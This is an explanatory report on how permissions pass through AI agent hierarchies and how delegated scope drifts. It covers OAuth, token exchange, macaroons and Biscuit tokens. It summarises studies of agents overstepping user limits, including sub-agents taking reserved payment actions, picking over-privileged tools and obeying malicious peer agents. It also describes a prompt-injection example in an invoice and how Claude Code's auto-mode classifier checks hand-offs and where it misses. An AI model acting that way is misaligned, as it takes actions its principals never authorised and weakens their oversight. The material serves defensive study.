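# Scope Drift, Liability and Revocation in AI Agent Hierarchies

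## What is an AI agent hierarchy, and how do permissions pass down it?

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that chooses actions and carries them out through tools, such as querying a database, editing a file or sending an email. An AI agent hierarchy forms when an agent hands parts of its task to other agents, which may hand parts on again. The principal is the person or organisation the agents act for. An orchestrator is an agent that splits a task and hands out the parts, and a sub-agent is one that receives its task from another agent, so an agent in the middle of the hierarchy can be both.

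When an agent delegates work to a sub-agent, it usually has to pass on permissions too, since a sub-agent cannot query a database it has no access to. Each grant of permission has a scope, meaning the actions, data, limits and purposes it covers. The delegation chain is the sequence of grants from the principal to the agent that finally acts. Revocation is the withdrawal of a permission before it expires.

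Ordinary software has delegated permissions too, but agents complicate delegation because of how they take instructions. South (2025) argues in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, that clicking a button in a conventional program is a clear and checkable sign of what the user wants. An agent given a scanned invoice and a voice command has to infer both the task and how much the user has allowed.

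### Why one agent hands work to another

One reason to use several agents is specialisation. An orchestrator can start separate workers to plan, retrieve documents or check a result, and give each only the tools and information it needs. Another reason is that the data or skill a task needs may belong to somebody else. *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem* (Jones and Blount, 2026) describes a restaurant's agent that urgently needs an ingredient and asks several suppliers' agents for prices and delivery times. A supplier's agent may offer a substitute if the ingredient is out of stock, but the restaurant's agent never sees how it arrived at that offer.

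*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that reviews 89 sources, ranks the parties by authority, with the human user at the top, followed by the deployer (the organisation that sets up the agent and puts it to use), the orchestrator, the sub-agents and finally the tools. The ranking gives little information about which parties are connected. A sub-agent may take work from two orchestrators or share a task with an agent at its own level, so the grants of permission form a network, called a delegation graph, rather than a single line. Sub-agents may also have their own instructions, memory and credentials, which the user has never seen.

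### Able, permitted, identified, accountable

An agent may have the technical means to do something without being permitted to do it. It has permission only if somebody who holds the right has granted it. Bucci and Lu, in *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, point out that people keep the two apart through rules and professional norms. An employee who finds the payroll folder unlocked knows that they still aren't allowed to read it. Software needs an explicit check, and without one an agent can do anything that is technically possible. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, draw the same distinction between the tools available to an agent and the tools it is permitted to call.

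Authentication verifies an agent's identity, which establishes where a request came from. A separate check, authorisation, determines whether that agent may take the requested action for a particular person. Many failures in later sections involve an agent that identified itself correctly and held a valid credential.

Accountability requires somebody to answer for an agent's action afterwards, so investigators need to reconstruct the delegation chain, meaning who granted what to whom and under which conditions. South reports that services often log an agent's request in the same way as a request from the user. If an agent sends an email from a manager's account, the log may show only that the manager sent it. Even a complete log does not settle everything, because an agent can stay within its permission and still do damage if the person who granted that permission defined its scope badly.

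### A delegated login, step by step

OAuth, a standard that Hardt (2012) set out in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, is the usual way to give a program limited access to an online service. Before OAuth, a user who wanted an outside program to fetch her data had to give it her password. The program had to store the password and could do almost anything she could do, with no time limit. She could shut out one program only by changing the password, which also shut out all the others.

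OAuth replaces the password with a token, a digital credential that a service accepts as proof of a permission. Suppose that a finance manager wants an assistant to read invoices in her company's accounting system. Four parties take part. The manager is the "resource owner", which in OAuth means someone able to grant access (the invoices themselves belong to the company). The assistant is the "client". The accounting system is the "resource server", and an "authorization server" handles the login and issues tokens. The login then runs as follows:

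1. The assistant sends the manager's browser to the authorization server with a request for certain scopes, for instance one named `invoices:read`.
2. The manager logs in at the authorization server and consents. The assistant never sees her password.
3. The authorization server sends the browser back to the assistant with a code that represents her consent.
4. The assistant proves its own identity to the authorization server, hands in the code and receives an access token.
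5. The assistant attaches the token to each request. The accounting system checks that the token is valid and covers the request, and then either returns the invoices or refuses.
6. After a set time the token expires, and the assistant needs a new one.

An OAuth scope is a short text label whose meaning each service defines. It conveys much less than scope in the full sense, which includes limits and purposes. Surapani and colleagues give the example of `email.send`, which permits sending but doesn't specify the recipient, the content or the task. Similarly, `files.read` doesn't specify which documents the task requires or when the task is over. The manager may well have told the assistant all of this in conversation, but the service checks only the label.

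Expiry is just as blunt, because it depends on time rather than on whether the task is finished. In an example in the standard *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues), a token expires 1,800 seconds, or thirty minutes, after the server issues it. Such a token can outlast a five-minute task by twenty-five minutes or expire halfway through a long one. For long tasks, the authorization server may also issue a refresh token, which the client can trade for new access tokens of the same or narrower scope without asking the user again. A client with a thirty-minute token can therefore keep its access for days. In *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, Tabata (2026) expects agents to make such arrangements more common, because they go on working long after the user's last instruction.

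### What a second agent can receive

Two protocols cover most of the connections relevant here. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to servers that offer it tools and data. The Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A) lets one agent give a task to another, independent agent and follow the task's progress. The number of tools has grown quickly. Surapani and colleagues cite a study that found 177,436 agent tools in public MCP repositories, all created between November 2024 and February 2026.

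Now suppose the manager's assistant leaves reading the invoices to a second agent, which specialises in retrieving company data. The assistant can give this data agent access in several ways.

The simplest way is for the assistant to give the data agent its own token. Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which the IETF, the standards body that publishes OAuth, defines as tokens that any holder can use in the same ways as any other holder. The data agent would thus receive all the assistant's permissions, including any it doesn't need for its part of the work, and the accounting system could not tell the two agents apart. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) prohibits this for MCP servers, which may accept only tokens issued for them and may not pass along any others. But support for these authorisation rules is optional, and agents that run their tools on the same machine take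 their credentials from the local environment instead.

A more careful assistant obtains a new, narrower token through the token exchange standard by Jones and colleagues. A program sends the authorization server the token it holds, names the service where it wants to use the new one, and states which scopes it needs. In the standard's worked example, a server that receives a user's request trades the token that came with it for one that works only at a backend server and only for a minute. Narrowing a grant as it passes on is called attenuation. Token exchange allows attenuation, but the authorization server's policy determines whether it happens (other token formats, covered in a later section, enforce it). An authorization server may also revoke the new token when the old one is revoked, but the standard does not link the two tokens or require this.

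The data agent may need nothing from the assistant if it already has its own account. OAuth supports this with "client credentials", which let a program log in on its own behalf or under an earlier arrangement. Many organisations use plain API keys for the same purpose, fixed secrets that work for whoever has them. A shared account lets the data agent serve the whole company with one login, but every request then reaches the accounting system under the same account, whether it began with the finance manager or a trainee. Only the data agent can check what each of them may see, and if it doesn't, anyone who can send it a request can read whatever the account can read. South notes that MCP had not fully standardised how a server should log in to the services behind it on an agent's behalf, and that developers often built their own solutions.

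Finally, the assistant may send only a message, such as a request to draw a chart from the attached figures. No credential changes hands, and the receiving agent works with whatever access it already has. This is the safest choice for the accounting system, but it still discloses the figures. Zhou and Zhang treat the use of an outside processing service as a disclosure that needs its own permission, because the right to read a record does not include the right to pass it on. The copy in the receiving agent's memory also has no expiry date. Any condition on its use, such as a rule that only one named person may see the result, is passed on only as text in the message, and only if the sender remembers to include it. The sender then has little means of checking compliance, because A2A treats the receiving agent as opaque. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the protocol, lists that agent's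 tools, memory, model and plan among the things the sender cannot see.

### Acting for someone and passing for them

The token that the data agent presents to the accounting system can identify only the manager, which Jones and colleagues call impersonation, or both the manager and the agent, which they call delegation. In impersonation, the accounting system cannot distinguish the agent from the manager within the rights the token covers. In delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and the token shows that it is using the manager's rights. A token field called `act`, for "actor", can record a whole chain of agents in this way.

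The names on a token do not determine how much it permits. A delegation token can name every agent in the chain and still give access to the entire accounting system, and an impersonation token can grant narrow permissions for a single use. Delegation records which agent acted for whom, which helps investigators and lets services treat agents differently from people. South recommends using it instead of impersonation for agents. In practice, the record may stop partway down the chain, because the authorization server decides whether to issue a token with both names. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), a proposal submitted to the IETF by an individual, adds that existing standards offer no consistent way to represent these relationships across different kinds of token.

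### The invoice example

The following sections use an example that combines these elements. A finance manager asks her assistant for a report on the company's first-quarter supplier invoices, to be sent only to the finance director. The assistant asks the data agent to retrieve the invoices, and the data agent passes figures to a charting agent run by another company. Meanwhile, an audit assistant, whose authority does not come from the manager, authorises the same data agent to read invoices for an audit. The data agent is therefore part of two delegation chains at once. At noon on Tuesday, the company withdraws the manager's permission.

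The manager's permission covered one quarter and one reader, but the assistant's token may cover all invoices and any recipient, and the charting agent may never have been told that the figures were confidential. Scope drift is the growing difference between what a principal meant to allow and what agents further down can do, or actually do.

Withdrawing permission for the report at noon may not stop all work on it. The data agent may hold a token that is valid for another twenty minutes, the charting agent already has the figures, and the finished report may be waiting in the outgoing mail queue. The audit still needs the data agent to read invoices, under a separate permission that nobody has withdrawn.

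If the suppliers' prices reach a competitor the following week, who is responsible for the leak: the manager who gave the order, the company that deployed the assistant and the data agent, the company that runs the charting agent, or a provider that supplied one of the models?

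## How do sub-agents come to do more than the user authorised?

In the invoice example, the finance manager's intended scope covers one quarter's invoices and one reader. The granted scope is everything her assistant and the agents under it have permission to do, and the exercised scope is what they actually do. Scope drift can be a gap between the intended scope and either of the other two.

Each of these gaps can occur without the others. If the token covers all invoices but the data agent reads only the first quarter's, the grant is too wide, but a log of the agents' actions would look normal because nothing has gone wrong. If the assistant emails the finished report to the whole finance department, it does something the manager ruled out, even though a permission such as `email.send` allows it. An agent can also act outside its grant, for instance by using a password it found in a configuration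 file.

Giving an agent only the access its task needs is hard, because OAuth permissions cover whole types of operation rather than single tasks, as Sharma, Jiang and colleagues note in *PAuth*. Surapani and colleagues add that approving a broad tool or account for an agent is a weaker safeguard than ordinary OAuth consent, because nobody yet knows which calls the agent will make.

*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) sorts drift by what expands: the data an agent reads, the purposes for which it uses a tool, the people or things it affects, or how long it stays active. An assistant that finishes the manager's report and then schedules itself to write another every quarter has drifted in the last of these ways, because she asked for only one report.

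### The authorization-execution gap

*The Authorization-Execution Gap Is a Major Safety and Security Problem* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines the difference between what a principal intends to authorise and what an agent executes. An agent has to infer the intention from its instructions. When it delegates work, the next agent has to infer the intention again from the text it receives, so a chain of four agents interprets one permission four times.

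They name three sources of the gap and illustrate them with a traveller, Alice, who asks for an economy flight to Boston tomorrow morning for under $250. The first is "delegation-level incompleteness", in which the instruction leaves something out. Alice didn't specify whether the $250 includes taxes, or what the agent should do if no flight qualifies. The second is "channel-level corruption", in which an agent mistakes material it encounters during the work for an instruction. If the booking site recommends business class for $40 more, an agent may treat the advertisement as Alice's preference. The third is "composition-level fragmentation", in which each agent sees only part of the task. A planning agent picks a morning flight, a ranking agent picks an economy ticket at $235, and a booking service adds $28 in taxes and fees without checking the budget, so Alice pays $263.

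An overspend like this could also result from an ambiguous budget or a misleading web page, and each cause needs its own remedy. A clearer budget, for example, would not correct a misleading page. Wu and colleagues therefore want developers to find out where a failure began before they choose a defence.

The paper is a position paper and contains no measurements. It also excludes failures of ability, in which the authorisation is intact but the agent plans badly. These failures are difficult to distinguish from a loss of authorisation. An orchestrator that leaves a restriction out of its summary has lost part of the authorisation, but it has also written a poor summary, which a more capable model might have avoided.

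Wu and colleagues also assume that the underlying authorisation system can be trusted, but sub-agents in several existing agent programs start with more permissions than they need.

### Inherited credentials and tools

Suppose the assistant starts the data agent as its own sub-agent, and the framework (the software that runs the agents) copies the assistant's login and tools to it. The data agent only needs to read invoices, but it can now also send email because the assistant could, even though nobody decided to allow that.

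Cai, Zhang and Hei (2026), in *When Child Inherits*, state conditions that a framework should meet when one agent creates another. For tools and services, the condition is:

Access(b) ⊆ τ(ρ(b))

Here b is the sub-agent, ρ(b) is its role, and τ gives the set of resources authorised for that role. Everything the sub-agent can reach must be in this set. If the data agent's role is to retrieve invoices, the set contains the invoice reader but not the mail tool.

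For memory, the condition depends on how much the sub-agent is supposed to inherit. Write m(a) for the parent's memory and m(b) for the sub-agent's. Then:

- with full inheritance, m(b) ⊆ m(a);
- with partial inheritance, m(b) ⊆ σ(a,b), where σ(a,b) is the part of its memory that the parent selected for this sub-agent;
- with no inheritance, m(b) is empty.

An agent's memory can include its chat history, stored files and standing instructions. A sub-agent that receives all of it gets information its task doesn't require and may follow rules that the user meant only for the parent agent.

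Cai and colleagues found that OpenClaw, a popular open-source personal agent, enforced neither condition. An OpenClaw sub-agent in an ongoing conversation receives the parent's full context, including the chat history and tool settings, and can fall back on the parent's login profiles. By default, sub-agents also get every tool except four that manage sessions. A data agent that only has to read invoices could therefore run shell commands, change files and browse the web.

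Hermes and Agent Zero, two other open-source frameworks, create sub-agents only for individual tasks and start each from a prompt written for its role, so their sub-agents inherit less memory. Neither framework checks tool calls against the sub-agent's role, although both expose fewer functions to sub-agents than OpenClaw does, and Hermes asks the user to confirm critical commands it recognises by keyword. Cai and colleagues attribute most of the difference to missing features. Neither framework has long-running sub-agents, and both limit inheritance only by convention, so a developer who added such sub-agents could easily introduce the same problem.

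The choice of language model made little difference. Cai and colleagues repeated their tests with models from five more vendors, and the weaknesses appeared with all of them. This would be expected if sub-agents exceed what the user authorised because of the framework, which assigns tools and memory before the model does anything.

*Ring-0 by Default* (2026) reports the same kind of inheritance in three command-line coding agents. The experiment covered nine combinations of product and permission mode, with five runs each. In all 45 runs, a sub-agent could write files outside its workspace if and only if its parent could. Sub-agents gained no rights that their parents lacked, but a parent with broad permissions created sub-agents with equally broad ones, whatever their tasks required.

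The condition on tools also has a weakness, because it compares a sub-agent's access only with its role. An assistant that may only read invoices could create a sub-agent with the role of payments clerk and still satisfy the formula. Cai and colleagues' proposed defence addresses this by forbidding a parent to grant anything it doesn't hold. Their model also assumes that every sub-agent has exactly one parent, so it does not cover the data agent in the invoice example, which takes work from both the manager's assistant and the audit assistant.

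### Data that travels inside a message

When the data agent writes the suppliers' names and prices into a message to the charting agent, the charting agent gets that information without gaining any new permissions. An inspection of its credentials would find nothing wrong.

*Facts Without Rules* (2026) examines what happens to the conditions attached to such data. Its 36 scenarios cover four ways one agent's output becomes another's input: a summary, a transcript that passes through a separate summarising agent, a shared memory, and a report for a particular audience. It also varies the form of the hand-off, from free text to a structured format with separate fields for facts and for the markers that limit their use.

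*Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the summaries in that experiment kept the facts but dropped the limits on using them. Explicit limits reduced privacy leaks, but the structured format was not reliably better than free text. When the experimenters corrupted a list of what was allowed, leaks returned. A "finance director only" field in the message to the charting agent would therefore help only if the data agent filled it in correctly and the charting agent obeyed it.

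Testers can miss leaks of this kind if they look only at the final result. The finished report may go only to the finance director, as the manager asked, even though an outside company's agent has already received the suppliers' prices.

### Restrictions lost in the retelling

Suppose the manager adds that nobody may send the report until she has approved it. The assistant summarises the job for a second agent, which summarises it for a third. By then the instruction may read "approval to follow", which mentions approval but no longer makes it a condition of sending, so the third agent sends the report without waiting.

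Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, tested this kind of loss in 1,296 runs with six model configurations. Each run had three stages. A reviewer with the full record identified an unmet requirement, such as a missing security approval. A second model call wrote a hand-off, and a third, which could not see the full record, chose an action. The reviewer had identified the requirement correctly in every run, so any weakening happened afterwards. The results for some of the hand-offs were as follows, with 120 or 72 runs for each type:

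| Type of hand-off | Requirement weakened or lost | Forbidden action chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement copied directly | 0% | 0% |
| Compression that keeps a fixed structure | 27.8% | 0% |
| Earlier exception offered as a precedent | 38.3% | 24.2% |
| Requirement fitted into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Compression over several steps | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Repeated assurances of low risk | 76.4% | 33.3% |
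| Approval left for a later agent to settle | 76.7% | 60.8% |

More damage to the requirements didn't always lead to more forbidden actions. Compression over several steps damaged nearly every requirement, but it led to about half as many forbidden actions as leaving the approval to a later agent. The rate of forbidden actions also varied widely between models. Across all types of hand-off, DeepSeek V4 Pro in thinking mode chose the forbidden action in 58.3% of runs, and GPT-5.4-mini never did.

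In a separate test with 64 runs per version, adding a label that marked the approval requirement as a reason to stop cut the last agent's rate of forbidden actions from 81.2% to zero. Describing the missing approval without that label left the rate at 73.4%.

Sun and colleagues set up the pressures themselves, so these percentages measure how much damage each type of hand-off does, but not how often agents write such hand-offs in ordinary work. They also told the last agent to treat the hand-off as authoritative and to proceed if it contained only a caveat. They simulated the "several steps" too, generating the whole sequence in one model response.

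A restriction can also fail because the fact that triggers it goes missing. Li and Wang (2026), in *Governance at the Boundary*, tested this with bank customer checks, using 100 variants of five cases. All versions of the system worked from the same policy manual, but an agent saw only its own tool results and the reports it received. The counts below cover facts that had to pass through two hand-offs in the versions with several agents:

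| Model | Single agent | Three-stage pipeline | Orchestrator with sub-agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0 of 16 facts lost | 9 of 16 | 22 of 26 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 0 of 27 | 1 of 30 | 1 of 18 |

The zeros for single agents are true by definition, because a single agent has no hand-off where anything could be lost. The gap between the two models is more informative. Splitting up the work would make the system unusable for this purpose on Qwen2.5-32B, while gpt-4.1-mini lost only two facts in 48.

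A poor hand-off can make an agent do less than the user wanted as well as more. In one case, the deciding agent escalated a harmless application because the hand-off had lost the fact that the customer's date of birth and nationality differed from those of a politically exposed person with the same name. Qwen2.5-32B's sub-agent version lost such reassuring facts in 14 of 16 runs, and lost a warning sign in 8 of 10.

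These results are weak evidence about current systems. The counts are small, newer ones have replaced both models tested, and the agents completed a case fully within policy in only 8 of 596 runs. The test also looks for fixed strings in the hand-offs, so it may count some paraphrases as losses.

A hand-off can arrive intact and still contain the wrong requirements. Chen and colleagues had an orchestrator turn a user's request into a list of requirements, which trusted code signed to make any later change detectable. In 1,440 runs with the small model Qwen3-8B, some final decisions still broke a requirement. When they supplied a correct list, no decisions did, so the remaining errors came from the orchestrator's reading of the request.

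An attacker could also exploit this step. One malicious line, inserted before the list was signed, raised the share of decisions that broke a requirement from 14.6% to 37.5% on Qwen3-8B, and from 16.7% to 97.2% on gemma-4-12b. The signature stayed valid because it certified the list, not what the user had meant. The tests used synthetic tasks and small models, but any system that relies on a model to extract the user's limits has the same weak point.

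### Permitted steps with a forbidden result

Suppose the company lets outside services see invoice prices as long as codes replace the suppliers' names. The data agent sends coded prices to the charting agent. Later, to fix the chart's legend, another agent sends the charting agent the list that matches codes to names. The company shares that list freely, because on its own it reveals only who the suppliers are. Together, the two messages reveal what each supplier charges.

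Each agent followed the rules it knew. Both messages would have passed an individual check, but nobody compared the combined result with the manager's original request. Wu and colleagues also describe a gradual version, in which each hand-off adds a little to what the agents may do until they may do more than the user authorised.

The data agent can also exceed its authority by using one task's permission for another. It is allowed to read several years of invoices for the audit and to write figures into the manager's report, but not to use its audit copies to fill out the report.

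Chen and colleagues' tasks contain a simple form of this problem. Each requirement concerns settings divided between two worker agents, so neither can satisfy it alone, and a third agent merges their proposals. With structured hand-offs and no attacker, the merged decision broke a requirement in 2.8% of runs with gpt-oss-20b and 8.3% with gemma-4-12b. Those figures include other mistakes, such as a misread requirement, so the share caused only by combining the proposals may be lower.

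### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy described a related failure in 1988. A compiler on a shared computer had permission to write to a system directory, where it stored usage statistics. The directory also contained the billing file. Users could tell the compiler where to save its debugging output, and one gave the name of the billing file. The user had no permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the bills. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it used one party's authority to act for another without distinguishing between the two parties.

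Agents are easy to confuse in this way because they take instructions in ordinary language. A supplier could write in an invoice that the reader should forward all other invoices to a certain address. If the data agent follows that instruction, the supplier has used the manager's permission. Security researchers call this prompt injection, where a model treats planted text as an instruction. It is also an example of what Wu and colleagues call channel-level corruption.

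Mellafe Zuvic (2026) argues in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* that the defaults of common agent frameworks make it easier for sub-agents to exceed what the user authorised, because these defaults treat giving an agent a tool as authorising its use. Such a framework controls whether an agent can call a payment tool, for example, but doesn't check for whom the agent is making each payment.

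Delegation makes it harder for an agent to tell whose instructions it is following. In Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, a sub-agent receives the orchestrator's instruction in place of the user's message. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* notes that every task therefore looks fully authorised to the sub-agent. Wu and colleagues argue that text from another agent should carry no authority of its own. This would protect the sub-agent, but it would then need some other proof of what the user allowed.

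Models may also trust other agents too readily. Cai and colleagues cite an experiment by Lupinacci and colleagues in which models complied with every malicious request from another agent, including models that had resisted the same request when it reached them directly.

A sub-agent with its own permissions can act as a confused deputy, using them for another agent that lacks them. This can give a chain of agents access that nobody earlier in the chain had. For example, a data agent with its own company-wide account could fetch any invoice for an assistant that is allowed to read only one quarter's invoices. A sub-agent that copies its parent's permissions cannot add access in this way, because it gets at most what the parent holds.

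### Does delegation itself widen scope?

Many writers assume that authority grows along a delegation chain. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems* lists unconstrained delegation chains among the ways delegated authority fails, and adds that every such failure gets worse over time. Both claims are plausible, but they rest on cases, and the threat model does not measure how often either problem occurs.

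Agents also take more than they need when they work alone, and a fair test has to allow for this. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) introduces ToolPrivBench, which covers eleven models and offers an agent six tools for each task. Three have low privileges and are sufficient, and three have higher privileges and carry more risk. Human reviewers discarded any task that the low-privilege tools could not complete, so an agent had no good reason to choose the others. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) summarises the finding that models often chose a more powerful tool than they needed, especially after a temporary failure. For instance, if a query for invoices timed out, such an agent might switch to an administrator's tool instead of trying again.

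*FORTIS* (2026) reports a similar tendency when agents select skills (packaged procedures they can load) and the tools that go with them. The pattern appeared across model families and subject areas, with no attacker involved. Both benchmarks test the choices of a single agent. They explain why a sub-agent with excess permissions may well use those permissions, but they provide no evidence that delegation causes this behaviour.

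*MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested delegation by giving the same 600 office tasks to single agents, trees of supervisors and workers, and networks of peers without a supervisor, using six model configurations. Each task reserved certain actions for the user's approval. In one, the agents had to check supplier payments and prepare them for authorisation but not issue them, although they had the tools to do so throughout. There was no attacker or planted text, so the agents' only incentive to exceed their authority was to finish the task.

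Single agents took a reserved action in at most 1% of tasks, and peer networks in 0.6–0.8%. Supervisor trees did so in 2.7% of tasks with one level of supervisors and in 19.8% with three. The deeper trees' task completion rate was 4.6 percentage points higher. An organisation that tested only task completion would therefore have chosen the structure in which agents broke the user's limits most often.

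On these tasks, delegation through layers of supervisors widened what agents actually did. Delegation alone does not explain the increase, because peer agents also handed work to one another and rarely overstepped. However, the peers completed fewer tasks (86.1%, against 97.1% for the trees), so they may have overstepped less partly because they stopped early. The deeper trees also had more agents, hand-offs and tool calls than the shallow ones, so Xu and colleagues attribute the increase to the whole arrangement rather than to depth alone.

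Their claim that the failure comes from coordination rather than the model needs some qualification. In a case study, a strong lead agent with weaker workers took reserved actions in 12.5% of tasks, while a team using the strong model throughout did so in 0.6%. This supports their advice against judging a system by its best model, but it also suggests that capable workers remove much of the problem.

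When Xu and colleagues added a check that compared each pending action with the user's original request, unauthorised actions fell in all six model configurations. This indicates that limits are lost during delegation, since the original request still contained the limit even when the worker's instructions no longer did.

Xu and colleagues measured how often agents exceeded what the user wanted when every task made the reserved tools available, so their experiment is weaker evidence about permissions themselves. A payment agent without access to the payment tool would have scored zero for overreach. *Ring-0 by Default* comes closest to measuring what access agents receive. Its sub-agents had exactly their parents' access to files, so delegation widened scope only in the sense that more agents held the same broad permission. None of these experiments followed agents in everyday commercial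 use, where the frequency of drift is still unknown.

### Checking hand-offs in Claude Code

Anthropic included a check on delegation in Claude Code's auto mode. In this mode, a classifier (here, a second language model) decides whether to allow an action, instead of the user being asked. Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production* that auto mode had become the default by August 2026. Under the earlier default, users approved 93% of permission requests, and Anthropic feared that many had stopped reading them.

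The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might bias it towards a bad decision, or the results of tool calls, which might contain planted instructions. When an orchestrator delegates a task, the classifier checks whether the user asked for it and can block the delegation. Anthropic put the check at this point because afterwards the task is no longer recognisable as the orchestrator's. A classifier that watched only the sub-agent would see an instruction that appears to come from the user.

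When the sub-agent finishes, the classifier reviews everything the sub-agent did, in case something it read while working had redirected it. This second check can only add a warning to the results, and the orchestrator then decides what to do with them. The check does not undo any harmful action the sub-agent has already completed.

Anthropic published error rates for auto mode as a whole, but not for the hand-off checks alone. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by the company's own staff. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, and 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. The last sample is the most relevant to scope drift, but it is small, and 17% of it is about nine cases. Vorwerck adds that, in the company's internal tests, the classifier caught more dangerous actions than developers did when they approved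 commands by hand.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it. A user who asks an agent to clean up a pull request (a proposed change to shared code) has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history, but the classifier could treat the request as permission. Anthropic tried to correct this by changing the classifier's instructions, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

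## Can permissions be made to shrink at every step of delegation?

Claude Code's hand-off checks depend on a model's judgement of what the user wanted. Attenuation instead puts the limit in the credential and narrows the permissions at each delegation. A service can then refuse a request outside the limit even if every agent in the chain has misread the task.

For any token T, let C(T) be the set of actions it permits, including the arguments an agent may use with each tool. Niyikiza (2026), in *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains*, a proposal to the IETF, requires that at every hand-off

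C(child) ⊆ C(parent)

If the data agent's token is derived from the assistant's, the data agent can do at most what the assistant could do. The same limit holds at every later delegation, because a subset of a subset is still a subset. A service only has to compare each token with the one directly above it to confirm that the last agent has no authority beyond the first grant.

### Equal or strictly smaller?

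The symbol ⊆ allows the two sets to be equal. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly argues instead that a sub-agent should receive "strictly fewer permissions than the parent". Its author is developing the Agent Identity Protocol, one of the token formats discussed below, and so has a stake in getting attenuation adopted. That protocol's own rule only forbids widening permissions.

The three coding agents in *Ring-0 by Default* gave every sub-agent the same file access as its parent, which ⊆ allows. The stricter rule would forbid equal grants, so somebody would have to decide which permissions each sub-agent can do without.

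But sometimes an agent should pass on all of its permissions. If the data agent holds only the right to read first-quarter invoices and hands its whole job to a fresh copy of itself, the copy needs that same right. A rule that permissions must shrink at every step would make the hand-off impossible, or encourage developers to give the data agent an unnecessary permission that it could later drop. The rule is also easy to satisfy without meaningfully limiting the copy. Niyikiza points out that a child with the same permissions and an earlier expiry is already more constrained than its parent, so taking one second off the lifetime might count as compliance.

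Containment therefore works better as the rule that services enforce. Giving each sub-agent narrower permissions than its parent is a sensible default for the software that starts sub-agents, except in complete hand-offs.

### What Token Exchange records

OAuth Token Exchange, the standard by Jones and colleagues that the IETF numbers RFC 8693, can record the chain of agents in its `act` field. After the assistant delegates to the data agent, the new token might contain:

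```
{
  "sub": "finance-manager",
  "scope": "invoices:read",
  "act": {
    "sub": "data-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "assistant" }
  }
}
```

The outer `act` field identifies the current actor, the data agent, and the inner one identifies the assistant, which acted before it. Under the standard, the accounting system must base its decision only on the main fields and the current actor. Earlier actors are recorded only for information.

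Even if a service used the inner field, it could not check the narrowing, because the field identifies the assistant but not what the assistant's grant covered. If the manager had limited the assistant to first-quarter invoices, and the authorization server then gave the data agent a token for all invoices, the record would look the same as it does above.

The authorization server may well have narrowed the grant, but the accounting system cannot check this. Two proposals would make the record more reliable. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) defines six ways to preserve and check the list of actors over repeated exchanges, which differ in how much of the list they disclose. *Chain Delegation for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a new token field with a verifiable history of each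 delegation. A trustworthy list of actors helps an investigator, but a service also needs the limits at each step to confirm that permissions shrank.

### A macaroon, step by step

*Macaroons*, a 2014 paper by Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, describes a token, the macaroon, that carries its own limits. Before passing a macaroon on, its holder can add restrictions, called caveats, without contacting the service that issued it.

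The construction uses an HMAC, a function that turns a secret key and a message into a short code. Anyone who has the key can compute the code again, but nobody can work back from the code to the key. Suppose that the charting agent fetches its figures from the accounting system itself instead of receiving them in a message. The permission then makes two hops, from the assistant to the data agent and from the data agent to the charting agent:

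1. The accounting system picks a random identifier N and computes s₀ = HMAC(K, N), where K is a secret key that it never shares. It gives the assistant N and s₀, which together allow access to all the invoices.
2. The assistant adds the restriction "quarter = Q1" and computes s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "quarter = Q1"), using the previous signature as the key. It sends the data agent N, the restriction and s₁, but keeps s₀.
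3. The data agent adds "fields = date, amount" and computes s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "fields = date, amount"). It sends the charting agent N, both restrictions and s₂, but keeps s₁.
4. The charting agent presents what it received. The accounting system starts from K, recomputes s₀, s₁ and s₂, and compares the last value with the one in the request. If they match, it checks that the request satisfies both restrictions.

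Suppose the charting agent wants the suppliers' names. If it deleted the second restriction, it would have to present s₁, which it never received and cannot derive from s₂. If it edited the restriction, the recomputed signature would no longer match the one it presents. It could validly add a third restriction, "fields = date, amount, supplier", but a request must satisfy every restriction on the macaroon, so the second would still block access to the names.

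Retelling weakened requirements in Sun and colleagues' experiment, but it would not weaken a restriction of this kind, because the accounting system reads the restriction directly and no agent summarises it. Birgisson and colleagues also allow restrictions that require proof from another service. The manager's rule about approval could become one of these, so that the mail service would send the report only after the company's approval system confirmed that the rule had been met.

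The guarantee fails if an earlier signature leaks. A macaroon is a bearer token, so an agent that found s₀ in a shared chat history could use it without any of the later restrictions.

Checking a macaroon also requires the secret key K, and anyone with K can create new macaroons. This is fine when the accounting system checks its own tokens, but a company would not want to give K to an outside supplier's server. Madden (2024) adds that macaroons have no formal standard, although they can carry ordinary OAuth fields, such as scope and expiry, as restrictions.

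### Tokens that anyone can check

Biscuit, an open-source token format hosted by the Eclipse Foundation, replaces the shared secret with public-key signatures. The signer uses a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but not forge it. The first block in a token sets out the rights, and each holder can append a block with further restrictions. According to the library's documentation, *Biscuit authentication and authorization token*, changing or removing a block breaks the signature.

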